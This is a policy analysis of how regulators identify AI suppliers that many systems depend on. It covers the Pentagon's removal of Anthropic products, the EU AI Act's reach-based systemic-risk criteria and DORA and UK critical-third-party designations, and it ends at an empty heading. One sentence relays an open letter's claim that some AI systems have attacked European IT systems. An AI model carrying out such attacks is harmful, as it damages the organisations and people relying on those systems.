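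The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved more than once. A memo from early March gave the armed forces 180 days, starting with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons. The court dates this memo to 5 March, and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to 6 March. The headline of The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) indicates that it allowed exemptions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order only on 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

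Contractors had trouble finding these uses because software firms buy from and build on one another, so the user of a program may not know that it relies on Claude. The Pentagon and its main contractors responded by sending questions down the supply chain. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's advice to contractors, describes questionnaires about whether any supplier's supplier used Anthropic's technology. Some included a warning that a false answer could be a crime. But the forms differed between offices, and at least one was worded so unclearly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

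Under the procurement rules behind these requests, a contractor generally has to make a reasonable inquiry and report any covered use within three business days. Unlike the incident rules in the EU, the UK and California, this duty can cover indirect dependence, because it leads each company to question its own suppliers. These inquiries can still fail when a supplier doesn't know or doesn't answer. They also go from the user back towards the model, so they can identify the scribe's language model but not the insurer that later receives the codes.

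Code was harder to deal with than live use. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance for products that included work done with Anthropic's help. The Star reported a warning that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Bun, for example, belongs to Anthropic, and Claude translated it into Rust. Blocking access to Claude does not remove a copy of Bun from a contractor's product, and testing whether the product contacts Claude would not detect it.

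The courts reached different conclusions about the two laws the Pentagon had used. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the presidential order and the designation under the first law, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, stayed in force. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this law does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, according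 to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement. People familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the department was still using Claude a week earlier, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on the BBC's story. Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to sort intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that this deep integration had made Claude hard to remove quickly. The spokesperson's statement to MeriTalk did not give a number of systems or contractors or mention code that Claude had written.

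## Criteria based on the number of users in EU law

EU law uses the number of users as one criterion for deciding which AI providers need extra oversight. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can consider how many businesses and individuals use a model. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has already placed ChatGPT under stricter duties because so many people use it.

### How a model enters the AI Act's strictest class

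The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

A general-purpose AI model can be classified as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). This is a hundred times the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold,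 or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

This calculation can miss a distilled model. A developer who trains a student model on a teacher's answers has to count the computation used for that training and, unless the answers are public, for generating them, but not the computation used to train the teacher. A student can therefore stay below the threshold even if it has learned much of what the teacher can do and feeds as many products as the teacher does.

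The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it decides that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. An explanatory passage in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, lists several of them, including the size of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its numbers of business users and end-users. The Commission should weigh the criteria together.

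*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI Act's two criteria that concern users. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume when the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no figure.

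### What 10,000 business users would show

The Act comes closest to counting dependent systems when it counts business users, because a company that registers for an API often builds something with it. But this count includes only direct customers. The scribe company in the billing example would count as one business user, however many hospitals and insurers receive what its model writes. Ten thousand shops that use a model to draft advertisements would meet the Act's threshold, although most of them could switch to another model in a day.

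Another problem is that "made available", read literally, covers businesses that could use the model but don't. A provider with 10,000 European business accounts could then reach the threshold on the day it releases a new model to all of them. The number would reflect the size of the provider's customer base more than how much anyone relies on that model.

Reaching the 10,000 threshold does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk class, because it settles only one criterion in the overall assessment. Neither user-number criterion applies to AI systems that aren't general-purpose models, so Perspective, which only scored texts, and the insurer's fraud detector could not qualify however many customers they had.

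According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from December 2027. Those rules cover finished systems based on their purpose, so they don't identify a model that feeds hundreds of such systems.

### No confirmed designation on reach

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list seems to be public as of early December 2026.

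Some unofficial websites reported a designation in June 2026, but the European Commission's later statements don't mention one. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began on 2 August, describes the duties of providers of the most advanced models without naming a designated model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes notifications from providers and technical discussions with them, but no designations.

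The enforcement steps so far have been requests for information. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Such a request does not put a new model under the systemic-risk rules.

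The Commission may have had little need to designate a model based on its reach, because the most popular chatbots probably run on models that already pass the computation threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computation. The threshold can therefore include too many models and still miss an important one. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to adjust it when changes in technology make this necessary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

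The Commission moved work on the designation criteria down its list of priorities for 2026, according to an internal document reported by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The review of the computation threshold remained a priority, and it was unclear whether the lower-priority items could still follow in 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The Commission can designate a model under the current Annex XIII, but providers don't know how it would measure their reach.

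### A proposal for measuring reach

In an older set of answers, the European Commission said it would draw on work by its Joint Research Centre (JRC) to clarify how it classifies models. The study by Röttger and colleagues is one of six reports by outside experts that the JRC published in October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The study is advice, and the Commission has not adopted it as policy.

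Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. They propose this measure:

reach = number of users who send more than N requests to the model within time T

One proposal is to count the users who send more than N requests within a period T, with T set to a month. N should be above 1, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. Where an online service doesn't require registration, its operator would count internet addresses instead of accounts, which is less exact because one person can use several addresses. For an API, the operator would count the customers who send more than N requests.

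Suppose N is 5. Someone who asks a chatbot 40 questions in a month counts as one user, and someone who asks three doesn't count. The scribe company, which sends 300,000 visits a day through one API account, makes 9 million requests a month and also counts as one user. Röttger and colleagues decided against counting requests because a single user can make many. Their choice suits a measure of how many people use a system, but it doesn't show which account's loss would affect the most medical records.

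The organisation that makes a model available would report its user numbers, even if another company developed the model. Amazon would report on the Claude models it offers through its cloud service, and the hosting company Replicate would report on Meta's Llama models. This would cover open-weight models, whose developers usually can't see who runs them. Only organisations with many users would have to report, and they would submit a simple spreadsheet once a month. Röttger and colleagues expect a cut-off in the thousands of users, which they think would leave hundreds of organisations reporting. The authority would add up the figures for each model. Reach would become a relevant factor only at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. Because nobody knows the current numbers, Röttger and colleagues recommend collecting reports for several months before fixing either threshold.

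This plan has a legal problem. The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, so a company that only hosts other developers' models might have no duty to take part. Röttger and colleagues count such a company as a "provider" because they use the word for anyone who gives people access to a model. They leave open whether the Act allows the reporting they propose.

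The proposal must also define what counts as one model. Röttger and colleagues use a dated release of GPT-4o as an example of a model, but the Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. Suppose a provider replaces a version halfway through March, and each version has 3 million users that month. The combined total could be anywhere from 3 million, if both versions have the same users, to 6 million, if none overlap. Grouping versions prevents an update from resetting the count, but the combined count doesn't identify which users received a faulty version.

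### Why the study rejects downloads and surveys

Outsiders can see how often people download a model from Hugging Face, mention it on social media or search for its name. Röttger and colleagues reject these figures because none shows how many people use a given model in a given month, or how many of them are in the EU. Closed models have no download counts, and anyone can inflate the number of posts about a model. The same objections apply to using these figures to count dependent systems.

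Surveys have other problems, because people usually know that they use ChatGPT but not which version they are using. An authority would also need large, representative samples in every member state, perhaps every month, because a model's use can rise and fall quickly. A survey of organisations could question people who know more, such as a hospital's IT staff. But the Pentagon's contractors struggled to answer similar questions even when a false answer could be a crime.

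Röttger and colleagues conclude that the figures have to come from the companies that offer the models. But a company that wanted to avoid the systemic-risk class would have a reason to report a low number of users, for example by choosing the strictest definition of a user. Uuk summarises an open letter from November 2026 in which civil society groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties already rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop its own ability to check them.

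### What an API count misses

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that counting API customers would probably understate a model's reach, sometimes substantially, because one customer can run a product with many users. They therefore want the operators of those products to report too. If a travel website runs a chatbot on a model it accesses through an API, the API's operator would count the website as one user, while the website might report two million. The total would count the website twice, once as an account and once through its users, but Röttger and colleagues consider the effect of such double counting negligible.

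The correction works when people use a model through a chatbot or something similar, but less well for the scribe. The clinicians use a product that gives them access to the language model, so on a generous reading they count, even though they don't type anything to it. The total is then 20,001 (20,000 clinicians and one API account), which is far below a threshold in the millions. The patients, coding tools and insurers don't count.

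The correction fails completely when no person is involved. If a bank's software sent every payment to a model for a fraud check, the bank would count as one API user, and the customers whose payments it blocked would not be counted.

### People and settings outside the definition

These gaps follow from the definition. Röttger and colleagues exclude "indirect exposure", such as reading an article that a model wrote, seeing posts that an AI system selected, or having a spam filter sort one's mail. They also exclude the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. They call this an alternative way of understanding reach, because it concerns where people use a model rather than how many people use it.

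Their choices partly reflect a concern that a widely used model with a political, racial or cultural bias could gradually shift what a society believes, although each conversation has little effect. This concern is a reason to count the people who talk to the model. But it doesn't fully explain why they exclude indirect exposure, since a misleading article on climate change can misinform readers whether they asked a chatbot for it or found it on a news site.

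Röttger and colleagues argue that if indirect exposure counted, every internet user could be within reach of every major model, and the figure would be useless for regulation. This is a good objection to counting everyone who has ever come across a model's output, because the number would be nearly the same for all large models. But requiring a minimum level of exposure could reduce the problem, just as N does for direct use. For example, an authority could count only the people whose mail a filter sorts every month. The harder problem would be collecting the figures, since these people usually don't know which model is involved and the model's provider doesn't know who they are.

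Counting dependent systems avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose one spam filter serves three email companies with 100 million customers between them, and another serves 500 small companies with the same total number of customers. Counting people gives the same result for both filters, while counting dependent systems gives 3 and 500. An authority can also ask the operator of each dependent system about its suppliers.

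The problem returns if the authority follows supply chains without a limit. Google, Amazon and NVIDIA were nearly tied at two steps in the map by Cen and colleagues, and with more steps most large suppliers might reach nearly everyone. The authority could set a minimum here too, such as counting a system only if it would lose at least a tenth of its function. If each link passes on half of the loss, the losses along a chain are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so only the first three systems count.

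Counting dependent systems is possible in principle, but it would take far more information than Röttger and colleagues ask for. They wanted a measure that companies could easily check for themselves. A company can look up its own users in its records, but not its customers' customers or how badly each would be affected by losing the model, so no single company could report the result.

The argument about internet users also doesn't apply to critical settings. For example, three hospitals that can't replace a model would be easy to count, but the measure leaves them out because Röttger and colleagues studied only the number of users.

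### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT met the threshold. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to minors, health, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

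This rule is much easier to apply than Annex XIII. It uses one number, and the Commission does not have to weigh it against a model's capabilities or prove that the service has caused harm. But the designation covers ChatGPT as a service, and the count doesn't include the systems built on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT could therefore still have 45 million users if every company stopped using OpenAI's API, or lose most of its users while hospitals whose scribes run on OpenAI's models depended on those models as much as before.

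The table applies the EU's user counts and a count of dependent systems to three invented cases in the EU. The chatbot supplies no other software, and its operator offers it as a search engine.

| Measure | Chatbot with 50 million monthly users | Language model behind the scribe | Fraud-scoring tool used by 200 insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business users, AI Act | 0 | 1 | Not a general-purpose model |
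| Röttger and colleagues' reach | Up to 50 million | 1 to 20,001 | Not a general-purpose model |
| Monthly users, DSA | Above the threshold | Not a platform or search engine | Not a platform or search engine |
| All dependent systems | 0 | The scribe, and the coding tools and fraud detectors that use its notes | At least 200 |

The DSA designation could also affect how the AI Act applies to ChatGPT. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) discusses a passage of the AI Act about models built into designated platforms and search engines. Under this passage, if the company manages its risks under the DSA, the Commission should presume that it has also met the matching AI Act duties, unless there are significant risks that the DSA does not cover. A fault that spreads through a model's API customers should fall under this exception because the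 DSA assessment concerns the designated service, so OpenAI should not be able to rely on ChatGPT's DSA assessment to cover it.

### Capability and reach as sources of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act ties systemic risk too closely to the capabilities of single models. The Act defines this risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things such as health or fundamental rights, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The European Commission (2025) likewise describes these risks in its guidelines as specific to the most advanced models.

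"Specific" could mean several things. Hacker and colleagues conclude, reluctantly, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. On this reading, a language model that writes wrong diagnoses into thousands of medical records poses no systemic risk if an older model would make the same mistakes, no matter how many hospitals use it.

Röttger and colleagues argue for the opposite reading and conclude that the Commission could lawfully take reach into account. They point to a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model can present systemic risk because of its capabilities "or" because its reach has a significant impact on the market. If the Commission designated a model on reach alone, the provider could cite the definition in its defence, and a court might have to decide between the two readings.

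Tying the class to the most advanced models also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. As new models appear, an older one can fall out of the class even if just as many people and products still rely on it. The DSA has less of this problem because its threshold is a fixed number of users.

Hacker and colleagues also compare AI with finance, where researchers study how losses pass between institutions as well as the condition of each bank. They propose four levels for AI: a single model that many organisations use, several models that fail in similar ways, models built into platforms, and models built into institutions such as the police or banks. The AI Act's definition mentions spread across the value chain, but both the computation threshold and designation apply to one model at a time, so the Commission could not use either against an error that ten ordinary models share.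 Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk by the harm it can do, and then decide separately which providers to regulate. A computation threshold could still help with that decision by sparing small companies or focusing on the most likely sources of risk.

Röttger and colleagues assess severity differently. They write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", whereas a highly capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They add that harms from reach are almost certainly happening already, because people use these models so widely. A rule based on reach would put more companies under the Act and could draw attention away from the most dangerous models. Events in 2026 give this concern some support. According to the open letter that Uuk summarises, the newest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and some AI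 systems have attacked European IT systems.

But the claim about catastrophes applies to biased or misleading answers from popular models, the risk that Röttger and colleagues examined. They set aside hospitals, infrastructure and finance, where a failure can do serious harm even if the model is mediocre and has few direct users. A day without a working payment system would still be less severe than an engineered pandemic, so there is a good case for keeping strict rules on capabilities. But those rules need not decide which models require oversight because of what relies on them.

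The duties would also be a poor fit. The Code of Practice concentrates on weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, though Röttger and colleagues think most of its commitments are general enough to also apply to risks from reach. If the Commission designated the scribe's model because so many systems use its notes, the provider would have to protect the model from theft and check whether it could help someone build a weapon. The hospitals and insurers would benefit more from advance notice of updates and continued access to the old version.

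## Criteria from financial supervision

Financial supervisors in the EU and the UK can put a technology supplier under direct oversight if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. They look at how many firms use the supplier, what they use it for and, in the EU, whether they could replace it. These criteria reflect dependence much better than a count of users does. The rules cover any kind of technology, so they can apply to a language model, and also to a fraud-scoring tool that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models leave out.

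Finance had a strong reason to develop such rules early because banks owe each other money and process each other's payments. Trouble at one bank can quickly spread to others, and a problem at a shared supplier can disrupt many on the same day. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), a guide from the UK's finance ministry, a Bank of England committee has monitored this risk since 2017, and cloud companies in particular since 2018. In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could make the financial system less stable unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly.

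Supervisors also had the means to identify widely used suppliers, because banks and insurers need a licence and an authority can order all of them to list their suppliers. In the billing example, no single authority is likely to have that power over the hospital, the scribe company and the insurer. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors have also scored the largest banks by the harm their failure would do, so they were used to ranking companies by their importance to others.

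EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent of them began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Those nearly 1,000 incidents came from a smaller number of separate failures, because one failure can lead many firms to file reports. Two-thirds of all reported incidents caused little or no disruption. Suppliers therefore cause problems often, but the count doesn't show that any one supplier could threaten the whole system.

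### The EU's two-step test

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets can jointly designate a technology supplier as "critical". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the detailed criteria. In the first step, a supplier has to meet every threshold in this table.

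| What the authorities check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of firms | The supplier serves at least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers |
| Share of assets | Those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
| Systemically important banks | It serves one global bank of this kind, or three others, or one other with a score above 3,000 |
| Other systemically important firms | It serves one clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository of this kind, or three firms of other types |
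| Difficulty of replacement | At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to switch |

All the thresholds count only services that support a "critical or important" function. A bank that uses a language model to write job adverts would not count, but one that uses it to screen payments for fraud probably would. The weighted measure of dependence described earlier could count one hospital as much as ten or twenty other customers. DORA's first step treats a function as either critical or not, which is cruder but easier to apply.

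The authorities calculate the shares separately for each category of firm. This matters because DORA covers about 19,000 firms, an estimate based on incident reports, which averaged 0.18 per firm. Suppose a supplier serves only three of these firms, all of them clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. If there are 20 clearing houses, it serves 15 percent of that category but only about 0.02 percent of all firms.

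Because a supplier must reach 10 percent of both firms and assets, it may not qualify if all its customers are large. A developer that builds a costly custom model for only the largest 5 percent of banks does not qualify through its bank customers, even if they hold half of all bank assets. It could still qualify through another category of firm, for example by serving enough insurers.

A global systemically important bank is one whose failure could damage the world economy, so a single such customer is enough for the third threshold. The "others" matter mainly to one country or to the EU. Each one's score is roughly its share of the national banking system on a scale of 10,000, so a score of 3,000 indicates a dominant bank. As the regulation is worded, a supplier must also serve systemically important firms outside banking, so one that sold only to banks would not qualify, however many it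 served.

The last threshold applies to the number of firms that cannot easily switch as a share of all firms in the category, including those that never used the supplier. A supplier that serves exactly 10 percent of banks meets it only if none of them can easily switch, while a supplier that serves half of all banks meets it if one in five of its customers cannot.

Suppliers that meet all the thresholds go on to a qualitative review. The authorities consider how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped, how essential the service is to firms' work, and whether the supplier's systemically important customers depend on one another. They also look at the alternatives on the market and the cost of moving data and workloads to them. The regulation sets no weights or pass mark, so the authorities must use their judgment. The supplier can submit a written response before they decide.

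### The supplier register

The authorities get most of their data from the financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and the authorities collected these registers before making their first designations, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers include private contracts, unlike the maps that researchers have built from press reports and public code. The registers are also meant to help show whether a customer could switch providers, which most of those maps leave out.

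Banks may overstate how easily they could replace a supplier, because a bank that admits it cannot may be asked by its supervisor why it has no backup plan. The data can also be nearly a year old, because the authorities may use what they had by 31 December of the year before the assessment. This makes little difference for a cloud company, but an AI supplier can gain many customers in a year.

The criteria are harder to apply to subcontractors. When a bank rents a language model through a cloud platform, its contract is with the cloud company, and the model's developer may not appear in the bank's register. Under the regulation's preamble, the authorities should assess subcontractors too, and designate them where appropriate. Since 16 January 2025, the qualitative review has also had to consider whether suppliers rely on the same subcontractors. However, the thresholds refer to firms to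 which a supplier provides services, without specifying whether services provided through another company count.

The authorities assess companies in the same group together, so ownership matters. If a bank uses Google's Gemini through Google's cloud, the whole service counts towards Google. If it uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the service counts towards Amazon, and Anthropic gets a share only if the authorities treat it as a subcontractor. Two models used by the same number of banks could therefore get different results.

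### A model developer under the test

Suppose the EU has 1,000 banks. A model developer sells directly to 60 of them, or 6 percent, and another 300, or 30 percent, use its model through a cloud platform. For simplicity, suppose all 360 banks use the model for a critical function and are of average size, and half of them would find it highly difficult to switch. The developer also serves enough systemically important firms to meet the thresholds for such firms. The result then depends on how many of the 300 banks name the developer as a subcontractor in their registers.

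| Cloud customers that name the developer | Customers counted | Share of banks | Share of banks that cannot easily switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6% | 3% | Fails |
| One in five | 120 | 12% | 6% | Fails on difficulty of replacement |
| Half | 210 | 21% | 10.5% | Passes |
| All | 360 | 36% | 18% | Passes |

To reach 10 percent of banks, the developer needs 100 recorded customers, so only 40 of the 300 cloud customers would have to name it. The threshold for difficulty of replacement is harder to meet. Half of the customers could switch, so the registers would have to show 200 customers, including 140 from the cloud platform. The registers can therefore omit about half of the indirect customers and still give the right answer, but not many more. The cloud company has at least 30 percent of banks in every row, so it would pass the first threshold whatever the registers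 recorded about the developer.

Even with a complete register, the developer might not pass. If only a quarter of its customers used the model for critical functions, its share would be 9 percent. Cloud platforms also tend to offer models from several developers, so a bank may be able to switch by choosing another model and repeating its tests. If fewer than 100 of the 360 customers found switching highly difficult, the developer would fail even though more than a third of banks used its model.

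For an outage, that is a reasonable result, since banks that can switch quickly need less protection. A silent change is different, because a bank cannot switch away from a fault it has not noticed. If an update made the model miss one type of fraud, it would do so at all 360 banks until somebody found out, no matter how many alternatives were on sale.

The developer could also dispute that it is a subcontractor. If the cloud company runs its own copy of the model under a licence, the developer may provide no continuing service to it. That copy would keep working if the developer's computers failed, so not counting the developer as a subcontractor makes sense if the concern is outages. But a flaw in the model would still affect both the developer's direct customers and the cloud company's customers.

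The authorities could still identify the developer despite the missing entries. They may use information besides the registers, so they could ask the cloud company how many banks use each model. A natural time would be their review of the cloud company's subcontractors. But they would need a reason to ask, because the developer's recorded share of 6 percent would not put it on their list for review.

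### The EU's designations

On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes them as large cloud companies, data centre operators, network and infrastructure providers, and makers of technology for the financial sector. It does not list AI model developers as a type. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026), the 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy.

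The EU therefore already oversees some of the companies through which banks rent AI models. Google and IBM train language models themselves, and the cloud platforms also sell models from independent developers. The designations do not show whether any independent developer came close to the thresholds or was even listed in the registers.

The total was still 19 in late July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The authorities may have revised the list since then as newer register data became available.

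So far, the EU's financial supervisors have dealt with AI developers mainly through the developers' customers. On 31 July 2026 the three authorities issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the statement places no new legal duties on the models' suppliers. But it is likely to make financial firms press AI suppliers harder for the contract terms DORA already requires, such as rights to audit the supplier, get data back and end the contract. A large bank may have the bargaining power to get these terms from a model developer, but a small one that rents the same model through a cloud platform has no contract with the developer.

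### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, HM Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The law requires it to consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms receive them. The criteria contain no percentages, and difficulty of switching is not a separate criterion. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* summarises the criteria as concentration, importance and "other drivers of potential systemic impact", the last of which would leave room to consider difficulty of switching.

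HM Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators: the Bank of England, the FCA, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. The supplier normally gets three months to respond, and the process takes about six months. HM Treasury can also designate a supplier without a recommendation, and it can remove a designation when a supplier is no longer critical.

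Each designation names a company, but the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that oversight covers only the company's systemic services to the financial sector. HM Treasury tells the company which services these are, and the regulators review them from time to time. A company's name on the public list doesn't show whether those services include its AI models.

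The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the regional cloud companies of Amazon and Google, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary and Oracle's British one. The regulators' rules for critical third parties had been in force since 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until these designations.

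In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that HM Treasury use its powers to designate the AI and cloud providers that are critical to the financial sector, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, later said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury. Lucy Rigby, then the responsible minister, replied that officials were still gathering evidence and that she expected the first decisions within the year. The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI.

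The Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as the second group of critical third parties on 17 November (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This brought the total to nine. None of the nine is an independent developer of AI models, and the government expects the number of designated firms to remain small.

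Two of the new designations, BlackRock and Form3, are closer to the problem of systems that feed other systems than the cloud companies are. Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* identifies BlackRock's designated service as Aladdin, a platform that other investment firms use to manage their portfolios and measure risk. An error in its risk figures could affect what many of those firms buy and sell, even if the platform never went down. Form3 processes payments for banks and runs its service on several cloud platforms at once so that payments continue if one fails. If any of those platforms belongs to the first four companies, the regulators now oversee both Form3 and one of its suppliers.

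There is evidence that UK finance relies heavily on AI from outside suppliers. The figure in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. "High-materiality" refers to the systems that matter most to the firms. A decision on designation would depend on whether the firms use the same few suppliers or many different ones, which the percentage alone does not show. The regulators should get better data from 18 March 2027, when firms must start reporting their important third-party arrangements in an annual register, according to TLT's *PRA, BoE and FCA material third party reporting requirements*.

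The developer with 6 percent of banks as direct customers would not be excluded automatically in the UK. If a few of those banks were very large and used the model to approve payments, the regulators could recommend it for designation at once. Its customers on the cloud platform are harder to assess, because HM Treasury's guide refers to services that a supplier provides to financial firms and does not explain how to treat a model that reaches them through another company.

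This flexibility lets authorities act on a supplier that a fixed threshold would miss, but also makes it easier to delay a decision. The EU designated 19 suppliers within about ten months of DORA taking effect. The UK's slower start may partly reflect its aim of designating only a few. Companies can also use DORA's thresholds to estimate whether they are likely to qualify, whereas in the UK they must wait for HM Treasury's opinion.

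In January 2026 the two sides' supervisors signed an agreement to exchange incident reports and risk analyses about the suppliers they oversee, mainly those that both have designated. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists.

### How supervisors score banks

Supervisors use a different method to pick out the global systemically important banks that appear in DORA's thresholds. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, averages five scores:

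score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) / 5

Each score is a bank's share of the total for a group of large banks, multiplied by 10,000. Substitutability measures how hard it would be to replace the bank in services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities. It is the only one of the five scores with a cap, which is 500.

Suppose a bank scores 300 in four categories and 1,000 for substitutability. Its average would be (4 × 300 + 1,000) / 5 = 440 without a cap, but is (4 × 300 + 500) / 5 = 340 with substitutability capped at 500. The 100-point difference is the width of one of the bands that determine how much extra capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The committee introduced the cap because substitutability had a larger effect than intended on banks that dominate services like these. JP Morgan has benefited most from the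 cap.

The method for banks averages scores across categories, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. A modest-sized bank can therefore rank as systemically important because it is closely tied to other banks. Under DORA, a supplier that misses one threshold drops out of the process. DORA also excludes any supplier that customers could easily replace, whereas the method for banks caps how much substitutability can raise a score. A supplier whose few customers could not manage without it would do badly under both methods, because the cap would limit its strongest score and DORA's 10 percent thresholds would exclude it.

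Capital requirements for banks also rise in bands according to their scores, so a small error in a bank's score usually matters little unless it moves the bank into another band. DORA's oversight of suppliers either applies or it doesn't, so it is more important that the registers are complete.

### The Systemic Risk Board's report on AI

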